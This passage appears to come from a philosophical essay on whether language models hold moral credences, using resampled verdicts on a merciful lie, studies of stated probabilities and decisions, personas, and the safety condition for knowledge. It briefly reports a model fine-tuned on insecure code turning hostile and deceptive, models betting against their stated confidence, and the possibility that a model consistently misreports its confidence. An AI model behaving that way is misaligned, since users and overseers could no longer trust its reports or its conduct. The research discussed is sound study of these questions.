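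Counting answers could still be a way to measure some models' confidence. Researchers would have to sample at the undistorted settings, check that equivalent phrasings give about the same frequency, and compare the frequencies with another measure of confidence over many questions. If a model answered "permissible" about 60 percent of the time wherever it stated a probability of about 0.6 and acted accordingly, the frequency would be a usable measure of its confidence, even without an explanation for the match.

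In older models, different measures of confidence did not always agree. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o factual questions along with evidence that gave the right answer only by luck, such as a guess or a vague memory. The models' confidence rose slightly when measured by token probabilities or repeated sampling, but there was no significant difference in the confidence they stated.

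### One hidden number behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's credence as a hidden number, z, that affects many answers imperfectly, rather than equating it with any single answer. They test whether an observer who estimates z from some of the model's answers can predict the others.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the party game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social science experiments in which one of two groups would have the higher average result. The study tested nine models at temperature 1, with 16 prompts about each case. The models had to give a numerical probability for one prompt, a rough likelihood on a five-step scale for two, and a choice between two options, such as whether to screen the patient, for the other 13.

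Twelve of the decisions came in three forms that should lead to the same choice. In one, for example, the instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 percent. In another, missing a sick patient was described as nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. In the third, the model could take a bet that gained nine points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. In each form, a model that weighs gains and losses by their probability should switch its choice at a 10 percent probability of disease.

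For decisions, their formula is

logit Pr(answer) = a + b·logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)).

The values of a and b depend only on the prompt, and z depends only on the case. The number b is positive and determines how sharply the answers respond to z, while a makes an answer more or less common whatever z is. To fix the scale of z, Smolin and Wilder assume that a model's stated probabilities equal z on average.

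They estimated a and b from about two thirds of the cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of case pairs that a prediction puts in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

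Asking the model for a probability did nearly as well as all the other questions together. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90 percent of the predictive performance above chance. This is better news for users than the failure of counting, because asking for a number is easy.

Concordance barely measures the effect of phrasing, however. Because every prompt has its own a, a model that accepted bets far less readily than it followed equivalent thresholds could still score well, as long as it ranked the patients in the same order. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test, in which they used the same a and b for all three forms. They left one form in one domain out when fitting the formula, then predicted the answers to it. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but were much worse for weaker ones, which often needed a higher probability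 to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

In a 2026 essay, Wilder explains that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. For it to have a belief, the predictions have to come from treating it as a roughly rational agent with that belief. The formula meets this requirement in a modest way, because a higher z always makes a model more inclined to act as if the patient is sick. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

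None of the three domains was moral, and each had an outcome that someone could check. A patient either has kidney disease or does not, and the game eventually reveals the werewolf. Developers can reward a model for good probabilities about such things, but they have no agreed answer for scoring its probability that a merciful lie is permissible, and no one could settle a bet on that question. Still, Smolin and Wilder estimate z from the model's answers alone, so researchers could repeat most of the experiment with moral cases.

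### Can one credence explain the lie?

Suppose the invented model has a credence of 0.6 that the lie is permissible, and b is 5. The logit of 0.6 is ln(1.5), or about 0.41, and multiplying it by b gives about 2.03. If a is 0 for phrasing A, the model answers "permissible" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.03)), which is 88 percent. If a is −3 for phrasing B, the total is −0.97, and the same credence produces a probability of 27 percent.

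The value −a/b is the logit of the credence the model must exceed before "permissible" becomes its more common answer. Under phrasing A it is 0, which corresponds to a credence of 0.5, so any credence above that is enough. Under phrasing B it is 0.6, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.65, so a credence of 0.6 is too low. On this interpretation, the question "Would it be wrong to lie?" raises the threshold for answering "permissible" but does not change how likely the model thinks it is that the lie is permissible.

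This also shows why counting failed, since the frequency equals the credence only if a is 0 and b is 1. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the decisions of stronger models switched more abruptly around a threshold, which corresponds to a large b, so their frequencies would exaggerate their credences. Temperature is less of a problem for the formula, because in a model that answers immediately, halving the temperature doubles a and b but leaves z unchanged.

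Two frequencies are not enough to establish that there is one credence, because other assumptions fit them equally well:

| Explanation | Credence under A | Credence under B | a under A | a under B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credence, different standards | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| Two credences, same standard | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| No credence, only an effect of wording | none | none | 2 | −1 | 0 |

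Even if the model has a single credence, the value inferred from its answers depends on which phrasing is neutral. If phrasing A raises the share of "permissible" answers as much as phrasing B lowers it, the same frequencies and the same b imply a credence just over one half. If phrasing B is neutral, they imply a credence of 0.45, which would mean the model thinks the lie is probably wrong.

Testing more cases would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the model has a single credence for each case, and its credence that some other lie is permissible is 0.7. The formula then predicts that it will answer "permissible" 99 percent of the time under phrasing A and 77 percent under phrasing B. If only the wording matters, both the other lie and burning a cat for fun will also get 88 and 27 percent. If the two phrasings elicit unrelated credences, they will rank the cases differently, and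 adding a second hidden number should improve the predictions.

But verdicts alone can't show whether a wording raises the standard for saying "permissible" or lowers every credence by the same amount on the logit scale, because the formula gives identical frequencies for both. A researcher would need to ask other questions about the same text. She could present the case in phrasing B and ask how probable it is that the lie is permissible, or whether someone who told it owes anybody an apology. If the wording only raises the standard, the stated probability should stay near 0.6 and the answers about apologies should not change. If it lowers the credence, the probability should fall to about 0.45 and the answers about apologies should shift too.

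### Probabilities that don't fit together

Rational credences obey the rules of probability. The probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, nothing is more probable than what it implies, and two descriptions of the same thing get the same number. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the probabilities that models gave in separate conversations often broke all three rules. Within one conversation, the stronger models mostly followed them. Consistency within a conversation is weaker evidence of a steady credence than consistency across separate ones, because a model can fit each new number to the ones already in the text.

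The rule about descriptions matters most for the lie. If "it is permissible" and "it would not be wrong" mean the same thing but the model gives them different probabilities in separate conversations, asking for a number does not remove the effect of wording. A researcher who uses stated probabilities to fix the scale of z would then get a different scale for each wording.

Models break some rules much more often than others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone in at most 10 percent of the English items. In other items, where the probability should have moved in one direction as some factor increased, the models reversed the order about 28 to 33 percent of the time. The models may seldom make the first mistake because it is a textbook one that their training texts probably discuss often.

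Credences should also change by the amount Bayes' theorem specifies when new evidence arrives. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian changes, while in others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. A model's updates may therefore look coherent or incoherent depending on how a researcher presents the evidence.

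*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated probabilities account for decisions. Four models were asked for the probability that a patient had a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about the patient, the diagnosis should give no further information about whether the patient has the condition. A doctor who puts the probability at 30 percent for many patients, but mostly diagnoses the ones who turn out to be sick, evidently knows more than her stated probability conveys.

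All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed this test, though the stronger models failed by small margins. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability improved predictions of the patients' true condition by an average of 5 or 6 percent for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 percent for Llama-4 Scout. The decisions also mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception among the combinations.

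The same models did worse on a purely probabilistic test. A credence should equal the average of the credences someone would have after learning the answer to a further question, weighted by how likely each answer is. If the friend is equally likely to want comfort or the truth, and the lie is permissible with probability 0.8 in one case and 0.4 in the other, the overall credence should be 0.6. On the medical equivalent, the models' numbers were usually much further from the weighted average than those of a statistical program that Yamin and colleagues used for comparison, and no model was consistently best. A model's probabilities can therefore violate the rules of probability and still guide its decisions.

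Incoherent probability judgments are therefore a poor reason to deny that a model has credences. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reports errors that resemble people's, and hardly anyone concludes from those errors that people are never more or less confident. A mismatch between stated probabilities and actions is a stronger reason. Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions*, asked models for their confidence on prediction market questions and then let them bet. The models often bet against the side that their stated confidence favoured. Smolin and Wilder found much closer agreement in the strongest of the models they tested, but they used different questions, so improvements in the models may not fully explain the difference.

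Even a perfect match would not prove that a model has a credence. Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests is closer to failing to disprove the stated probability than to confirming it, since a sophisticated model could consistently misreport its confidence. Keeling and Street have a more basic doubt. They understand a credence as a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and a model might produce sensible probabilities from statistical patterns in text without having any such state. In 2024 they wrote that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence was inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen the case for credences, because a state like confidence would explain why one number predicts so many answers. But the number could also summarise separate processes that happen to produce matching answers about kidney patients and might not do so about lies.

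### What a moral credence is about

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts, but she doesn't know whether she has to donate the money, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This kind of uncertainty, which remains when the facts are clear, is moral uncertainty.

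MacAskill and colleagues describe such a person as dividing her credence among moral theories, or among answers to a narrower question, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. They sometimes write the credences as numbers but don't assume that people's credences are that precise.

A credence about the lie can combine moral and factual uncertainty. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a view that permits merciful lies, 0.3 in a view that forbids them, and 0.2 in a view that permits them only if the person lied to would rather be comforted. If she thinks there is an even chance that the friend would rather be comforted, her credence that the lie is permissible is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the prompt adds that the friend has always hated being deceived, her credence should fall to 0.5, although her moral views have not changed. To measure a model's moral uncertainty, a researcher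 has to state such facts in every version of the prompt.

Moral credences also relate to decisions less simply than credences about kidney disease do. A person who thinks the lie is probably permissible may still refuse to tell it because she is sure that telling the truth is permissible and thinks the lie, if wrong, would be seriously wrong. A model's advice against the lie in such a case therefore does not show that its credence that the lie is permissible is below one half.

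### Certitude, importance and robustness

Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) distinguishes three ways in which moral judgments vary, which Lenman reviews in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (2003). Certitude is how confident someone is in the judgment. Importance is how much better or worse they take one thing to be than another. Robustness is how stable their confidence is when they get new information. For example, Ridge, a philosopher who also uses the distinction, is more certain that pain is bad than that white lies are permissible. This is a difference in certitude, and it doesn't show how bad he thinks any particular pain is.

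Credence is only a matter of how certain someone is, but some measurements of models confuse certainty with moral importance. On a scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable", a rating near the middle might come from someone who is unsure about a grave matter or from someone who is certain that an act is slightly wrong. The numerical ratings in Huang's experiments are ambiguous in this way, so they can't be converted into credences.

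Repeating a prompt does not measure how robust a model's credence is, because it gives the model no new information. Two models might each have a credence of 0.6 that the lie is permissible, but a single argument might move one to 0.9 and barely move the other. A researcher would have to give both models the argument to find out. A paraphrase adds no new information either, so a model that changes its verdict when the prompt is paraphrased has a different fault from a person whose opinion is easily moved by reasons.

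Smith uses the distinction against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are attitudes such as approval, not beliefs. Approval can vary in strength and duration, but it seems to have no third dimension. MacAskill and colleagues also call this a real challenge for non-cognitivists in a later chapter of their book, whereas anyone who thinks moral judgments are beliefs can treat certitude as degree of belief.

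One reply, in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, begins with Spinoza's remark that a person can love and hate the same thing at once and vacillate between the two. For a non-cognitivist, moral uncertainty might be this kind of vacillation. A model that approves of the lie in most answers and disapproves in the rest would then somewhat resemble an uncertain person. But Spinoza's person has both emotions at once and feels the conflict. The model's answers come from separate conversations, and it may show no sign of conflict within any of them.

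### Being unsure and being sure that there is no answer

A model might also split its verdicts on the lie because neither verdict is correct according to its moral views. MacAskill and colleagues allow for moral theories on which some values are incomparable. If honesty and kindness are incomparable, lying might be neither better nor worse than telling the truth, and the two might not be equally good either. On their usual definition, an act is permissible if no alternative is better, so such a theory would permit both the lie and the truth. Someone could go further and hold that there is no fact about whether the lie is permissible, perhaps because "wrong" is vague in cases like this.

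Suppose one person has a credence of 0.5 that the lie is permissible and 0.5 that it is wrong. Another has a credence of 0.9 that the question has no determinate answer and 0.05 in each verdict. If both have to choose "permissible" or "wrong", both may choose at random. But the first has a reason to keep thinking, while the second expects further thought to be useless. A single z cannot represent this difference, because it allows only two possibilities. Smolin and Wilder needed only two, since their patients either had kidney disease or did not.

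Models seldom say that a case is undecided, even when they have the option. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people and language models could choose which of two patients should receive a kidney or flip a coin. The models chose the coin far less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference. The models may have been confident in their choices, or they may tend to name a patient regardless, as other models tend to say "no".

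Some evidence from inside models points the other way. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes to detect moral concerns such as care and loyalty, then examined how models represent dilemmas in which two concerns conflict. The representation of a dilemma partly combined those of the two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The paper concludes that a model represents the moral tension rather than a judgment that has already resolved it. If so, a model might have no credence in either verdict before it is prompted for one. However, the model could still represent a verdict elsewhere.

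A researcher could test for this by asking the model for three probabilities: that the lie is permissible, that it is wrong, and that there is no determinate answer. She would have to vary the order and wording of the options. If the model consistently gave 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, that would be evidence that it has a credence of 0.6 that the lie is permissible. If it gave most of the probability to "no determinate answer" but chose "permissible" 88 times in 100 when offered only two options, the 88 percent would show how it answers when it has to pick a side, not its credence that the lie is permissible.

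## Which entity would hold the belief

A hundred answers about the lie could come from one believer asked a hundred times, or from a hundred short-lived believers that each answered once. When a person says "permissible" on Monday and "wrong" on Tuesday, we know the same person gave both answers. Two conversations with a language model have less in common. The same trained model produces both, but they run separately, often on different computers, and usually neither has access to the other.

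### Models, machines and conversations

Chalmers asks what users are talking to when they talk to a language model. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin review his answer and add two of their own.

One candidate is the model itself, meaning its design and its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Chalmers rejects it for three reasons. The model is abstract, like a recipe, and might never run anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, but whatever the user is talking to seems to take in what they say. It also behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it.

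The hardware is no better a candidate for the entity that holds the belief. A provider may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on many users' conversations at once, so no machine corresponds to one conversation.

The remaining candidate is the instance, meaning the model as it runs on the text of one conversation, wherever the computing happens. A post called *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though computers around the world share in running it. Some services switch from one model to another in the middle of a conversation, so Chalmers identifies the user's conversation partner with the thread, the series of instances that carry on the conversation one after another.

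Beckmann and Butlin think a switch of models probably brings in a new mind. As a model processes each word, it stores information that later steps retrieve. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began writing the line, and steered it towards that ending. A different model that took over halfway through the line would receive the words but not the stored information. It would have to compute its own, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

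They use the same mechanism to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. For the lie, it makes no difference whether the thread or the instance holds the belief, since one model gives all the answers.

### Characters and personas

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that the underlying model has beliefs. A model continues text in the way that best fits what came before, so a chatbot plays whatever character the conversation suggests. That character can appear to have beliefs, but the model playing it has no true voice of its own.

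The chatbot also does not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. When the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had not chosen one at the start. In the same way, a range of characters remains possible during a conversation, and each reply narrows the range.

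They also propose regenerating replies to distinguish between kinds of false statement. If the replies vary widely in meaning, the chatbot is making things up. If they hardly vary, it resembles someone who is wrong in good faith, or perhaps a deliberate liar, whom questions in other contexts might expose. The test works badly for the lie to the dying friend. At a temperature near zero, phrasing A always produces "permissible", which looks like good faith, but at temperature 1, 12 of 100 replies from the same model contradict that verdict. Phrasing B reverses the usual verdict. A liar might also change an answer for a different listener, but phrasing B contains no information about the listener that a liar could exploit.

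Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. They say the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down after that training. Dung and Thormann (2026) also complain that researchers use "roleplay" in many potentially contradictory ways, so the word alone doesn't establish which entity holds a belief.

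Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, users of a chatbot are mostly dealing with the same character.

Beckmann and Butlin call such a character a persona if it has a stable profile that can recur across conversations. Their best evidence that personas are more than passing roles comes from training that produced harmful behavior. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, it gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Other researchers found that they could strengthen or weaken this "evil" persona by shifting models' activations along certain directions.

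A role can be much shallower than the evil persona. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, and a model playing a historical figure keeps largely the same internal representation of what is true. That representation changes more widely in the evil persona.

These findings suggest two more candidates. A believer might be the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, so a change of persona would bring a new believer. Or it might be the machinery in the model that produces a persona, in which case the Assistant would be one believer taking part in many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose among these two and the instance. They also admit that the second proposal works only if personas have real boundaries, for which the evidence is partial. The main study of how personas relate to one another covered 275 roles in three open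 models.

### How much the reasoning matters

Smolin and Wilder measured how much separate runs of the same model differ after each has written its own reasoning. They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was. The prompt didn't ask for a number, so the reasoning could influence the later answers without fixing them. After each piece, they asked the model for a probability five times. This produced 25 probabilities per case, or 750 for each model in each domain.

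Their measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation that comes from differences between groups. Here a group is the five answers that follow the same piece of reasoning:

intraclass correlation = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

The measure is 0 if the answers don't depend on which piece of reasoning came before them, and 1 if all five answers after each piece are identical and answers differ only between pieces. Smolin and Wilder found values around 0.5.

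An intraclass correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot of disagreement within each group of answers that follow the same reasoning. Suppose the group averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the answers within each group also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The intraclass correlation is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. Two answers that follow different reasoning typically differ by about 20 points, and two that follow the same reasoning still differ by about 14. Some of this remaining variation may come from a second round of reasoning, because the prompt for the number also asked the model to reason first.

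The intraclass correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences are. If both standard deviations were 1 point instead of 10, it would still be 0.5, but all 25 answers would be nearly the same.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's weights or its reasoning did more to make its behaviour predictable. They sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave the model all 16 of their prompts after each one. They could predict the model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and its stated probabilities from its decisions, better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. When the two followed different pieces, the predictions were usually still better than chance. Runs of one model therefore have a good deal in common before they start to reason, but Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute different beliefs to different instances. They don't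 claim to have settled which entity holds the beliefs.

None of the cases was moral, so the share could be higher or lower for moral questions. All reasoning about a patient must account for the same age and blood pressure history, which probably pulls the estimates together. Reasoning about the lie can start from kindness or from honesty, and the case doesn't determine how much each should count. But training may have made a model's answers to common dilemmas so fixed that it reaches them whatever reasoning it writes. The experiment also left out the GPT-5.6 models that Smolin and Wilder tested elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether stronger models depend less on the reasoning they happen to write.

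### The lie without reasoning

When the model answers phrasing A immediately, the 100 runs differ only in the random draw that selects the answer. If instances have beliefs, all 100 therefore have the same beliefs until the draw, and the 12 that go on to answer "wrong" don't yet disagree with the other 88.

Instances of the model could disagree after their verdicts are drawn, if each firmly defends whichever verdict its text contains. A researcher could test the source of this firmness by replacing some of the drawn verdicts with their opposites and then asking whether the liar owes anyone an apology. If the instances defended the planted verdicts just as readily, the verdict in the text would be producing the later view, and the original answer would not have expressed an existing belief.

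If the believer is the model itself, the 88 answers for one verdict and the 12 for the other all come from the same source, which on a dispositional account falls well short of believing either verdict. Belief is much easier to attribute to a single instance, because the verdict then has to stay the same only within one conversation. A model can meet that low standard just by staying consistent with its own earlier text. Attributing the belief to the instance also gives a user little reassurance. Even if his instance firmly believes what it tells him, another sample could have given him an instance that believed the opposite, which bears on whether the belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false.

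Personas don't explain the 12 answers either, because the persona is also the same in every run before the draw. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, a lenient and a strict character might both still be possible at that point, and the draw would select one. But a single character who wavers would produce the same counts.

### The lie after reasoning

Instances can diverge in their reasoning before any of them gives a verdict. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could play twenty questions properly if it first wrote down its object in a hidden monologue. Reasoning that reaches a conclusion about the lie could settle the verdict in the same way, and regenerating only the final answer would then not change it.

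In the earlier version of the example with reasoning, the 80 runs that discuss the friend's pain answer "permissible" 97 percent of the time, and the 20 that discuss his right to the truth do so 52 percent of the time. The intraclass correlation is

(0.8 × (0.97 − 0.88)² + 0.2 × (0.52 − 0.88)²) / (0.88 × 0.12) = 0.31.

Of the 12 runs that end in "wrong", nearly 10 come from the group that discussed the truth. Just before answering, those instances were almost evenly balanced between the two verdicts. So most of the "wrong" verdicts come from undecided instances, and hardly any from firm ones.

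The same 88 percent could also come from real disagreement between instances. If 88 runs produced reasoning that always led to "permissible" and 12 produced reasoning that always led to "wrong", the intraclass correlation would be 1, and each instance's verdict would be settled before it answered. Counting final verdicts can't distinguish these cases. A researcher would have to sample several answers after each piece of reasoning, as Smolin and Wilder did.

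If the model is the believer, both patterns are instability in one believer. The second is at least familiar in people, who may also reach different conclusions about a hard case depending on which consideration occurs to them first.

The same problem arises if the believer is the Assistant persona across all its conversations, because it would then hold opposite views of the lie at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin argue that such a believer is possible. If two users told the persona conflicting things about a recent event, it would believe a different account in each conversation, much as a person believes different things at different times after different experiences. Their argument doesn't apply to the direct answers, because every conversation began with the same prompt and no user added anything. It applies to the answers given after reasoning only if a model's own reasoning counts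 as an experience.

### Did the prompt change the persona?

Phrasing B might produce a different verdict because it brings out a different persona. In that case, comparing the answers to A and B would be like comparing two people's answers. But a small change of wording seems unlikely to change the persona, since the evidence Beckmann and Butlin review suggests that an assistant leaves its usual persona only under pressure, such as a long conversation about its own consciousness. If the Assistant persona answers both phrasings, the difference between 88 and 27 percent shows that the Assistant's own verdict is unstable.

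Researchers could test this by changing the model's activations. The study of 275 roles found a main direction in the activations that runs from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. If phrasing B shifted the activations along this direction, researchers could shift them back and check whether the verdict changed back too. Beckmann and Butlin tried a similar intervention on Qwen 3 32B, after a conversation that had led it to call itself a "ghost in the machine" in ten answers out of ten. They shifted only the stored information about its earlier replies towards the assistant end, and it then called itself a "language model" in all ten.

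A prompt that tells the model to answer as a strict hospice chaplain is a different case, because it may reverse the verdict by giving the model a role without replacing the Assistant persona. The chaplain's "wrong" would then be part of the role, and a researcher who counted it as a flip would be mistaking role-play for a change of belief.

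## Safe and unsafe belief

Suppose the invented model believes the lie is permissible once it has said so, and the lie really is permissible. The belief is then true but seems unsafe, because another draw would have left the model believing the opposite. Several philosophers argue that knowledge requires a safe belief, meaning one that could not easily have been false. If they are right, the model doesn't know that the lie is permissible.

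### Three definitions

Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a clock that reads twelve and correctly believes that it is noon, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a good reason for her belief, but she doesn't know that it is noon, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes sooner.

To say what "easily" means here, philosophers use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A close world differs only slightly from the actual one in the circumstances in which the person forms the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three versions of the condition:

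- For Ernest Sosa, a belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true. In every close world where she believes the same thing by the same method, she is right.
- For Timothy Williamson, someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Similar cases can include other beliefs that she might have formed in a similar way.
- For Duncan Pritchard, a belief is safe if it is true in all the closest worlds where the person forms it in the same way, and in most of the other nearby ones. He therefore allows a few errors in worlds slightly further away.

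Williamson thinks we decide which cases are similar enough partly by asking whether the person knows, so he does not offer his version as a mechanical test.

A belief is unsafe only if the believer could easily have formed a false belief instead, not if she could easily have formed none. A woman who sees a car coming might easily have turned to look at a squirrel and formed no belief about the car, but her belief is still safe. Likewise, a model that output "permissible" in 88 of 100 draws and gave no verdict on the lie in the other 12 could have a safe belief. The invented model's other 12 answers count against safety because they were all "wrong" rather than no verdict.

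*Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) argues that knowledge does not have to be safe, and *Global Safety*, which defends a version of the safety condition, quotes a well-known counterexample. A man drinks pure water next to a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless toxin in his glass. He seems to know that he is drinking pure water, although he could easily have been wrong. But losing the lottery would have changed what was in the glass, whereas a contrary draw changes only the model's response to the lie, not the lie itself. The model's case is more like reading the correct time from a stopped clock. Someone who finds the water example convincing can therefore still deny that the model's lucky verdict is knowledge.

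### Truths that could not have been false

Necessary truths hold in every possible world. In an example from *Global Safety*, Paige multiplies 12 by 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, gives random answers. It shows 156, so she gets the right answer by luck. Her belief is still safe on Sosa's definition, because there is no world in which she believes that 12 × 13 = 156 and is wrong.

Basic moral truths may be necessary too. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, start from the common view that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, such as motive or consequences. A complete non-moral description of the lie would then settle whether it is permissible. If every act that fits the description is permissible, that is true in every world. A model that affirmed this truth through a lucky draw would have a safe belief on Sosa's definition, however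 often it denied the same truth in other draws.

The problem remains even if the condition applies only to truths that could have been false. Suppose evolution has made every frog in a certain place green, and a colour-blind man there looks at a frog and believes it is green. His belief is true in all the close worlds, but he doesn't know the frog's colour.

The usual fix is to ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false belief, even if this one could not have been false. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. Only the first is true, and even if the coin picks it, the same toss could easily have produced the false belief. Sampling between "permissible" and "wrong" is like this toss, but with a weighted coin.

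In Clarke-Doane and Baras's version of safety, a belief is safe if the person could not easily have used the same method and had a false belief about the same question or a similar enough one. They give the example of someone whose rules for calculating tips are mostly unreliable but give the right answer for 20 percent of $9.98. Her belief about that tip is unsafe because she would have gotten the tip wrong on other bills. By the same reasoning, a model's verdict on one lie could be unsafe because the model misjudges similar lies, even if it never changes its verdict on this one.

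Philosophers disagree about how far this extends. *Global Safety* objects that Williamson never explains what makes two propositions similar, and proposes counting only errors the person could have made in the same inquiry. *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's repair still fails for necessary truths. The dispute matters less for resampling, because both verdicts answer the same question about the same case. A repair that ignored such a direct conflict would also make it hard to explain what is wrong with Paige's belief.

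### Why a steady moral belief may be safe

Clarke-Doane developed his use of safety in reply to debunking arguments, which are meant to discredit our moral beliefs by explaining where they came from. The philosopher Richard Joyce, for example, argues that natural selection would have led people to make moral judgments whether or not any of them were true.

Evidence can count against a belief by suggesting that it is false, or it can undermine the belief by casting doubt on how someone came to hold it. Clarke-Doane and Baras defend the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives a reason to doubt that the belief is safe or that it is sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false.

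They argue that the evolutionary explanation gives no such reason. If basic moral truths are necessary, they could not easily have been different. The explanation also doesn't show that we could easily have had different moral beliefs, and debunkers often say that evolution made some of our actual beliefs inevitable. Our belief that Hitler was wicked is sensitive, because if he had not been wicked, he would have behaved differently and we would not have thought him wicked. On the standard view, beliefs in necessary truths are sensitive by default, because there is no possible world in which they are false.

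This defence depends on both the moral truths and the beliefs being stable. Resampling shows that a model may lack stable beliefs. Clarke-Doane and Baras give the example of a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its denial. Anyone who learns that she has taken it has a reason to doubt her belief, because she could easily have had the opposite one. A user who learns that the model answers "wrong" in 12 of 100 draws has a similar reason to doubt its verdict on the lie.

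The same defence could work for a model that condemns burning a cat for fun in every sampled answer, however the question is worded. Its training may have fixed that judgment as firmly as evolution is supposed to have fixed ours. But training could fix a false judgment just as firmly, so the defence shows only that the belief is safe if it is true.

### From a second draw to an unsafe belief

The argument that contested verdicts are unsafe has four premises:

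1. The model's verdict expresses an outright belief.
2. Another draw from the same prompt is a close case of the same method.
3. Some draws give the contrary verdict.
4. The two verdicts cannot both be true, and the moral truth does not change between draws.

So even when the model's verdict is true, the model could easily have formed a false belief by the same method, which makes its true belief unsafe.

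Someone who thinks belief requires stable dispositions will reject premise 1, since before the draw the model was disposed to give either verdict. The best reply is that the belief may begin with the verdict. An instance that has written "permissible" might keep to that view for the rest of the conversation, even when a user asks it to think again. It would then be like someone who had no settled view before taking the pill but has one now. On this reply, we can't tell from the verdict alone whether premise 1 is true, because that depends on what the instance does later in the conversation.

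Premise 2 faces an objection from determinism. The program computes its pseudo-random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so with that seed the model could only have answered as it did. Williamson discusses a similar worry using a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Even if the laws of nature determine whether the ball falls, it is not safe from falling, because a slightly different starting position would have made it fall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that, in a deterministic universe, a different starting position requires a different past, and it is unclear whether a world with that past would still be close. This is less of a problem for a language model, because a user who sends the prompt a second later will usually get a different seed while nothing relevant to the lie changes.

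Another objection to premise 2 is that a second draw would produce a second instance, whose mistake would not belong to the first. But a conversation can still produce either verdict until the program draws one, so the same instance could have ended up with either belief.

Premise 3 is true of some questions but perhaps not of others. A few repeats, such as the three in the Reddit study, can easily miss a contrary verdict. If n independent draws contain no contrary verdict, we can be 95 percent confident only that the contrary rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05 when n is large. Even after a hundred identical answers, the contrary rate could be nearly 3 percent.

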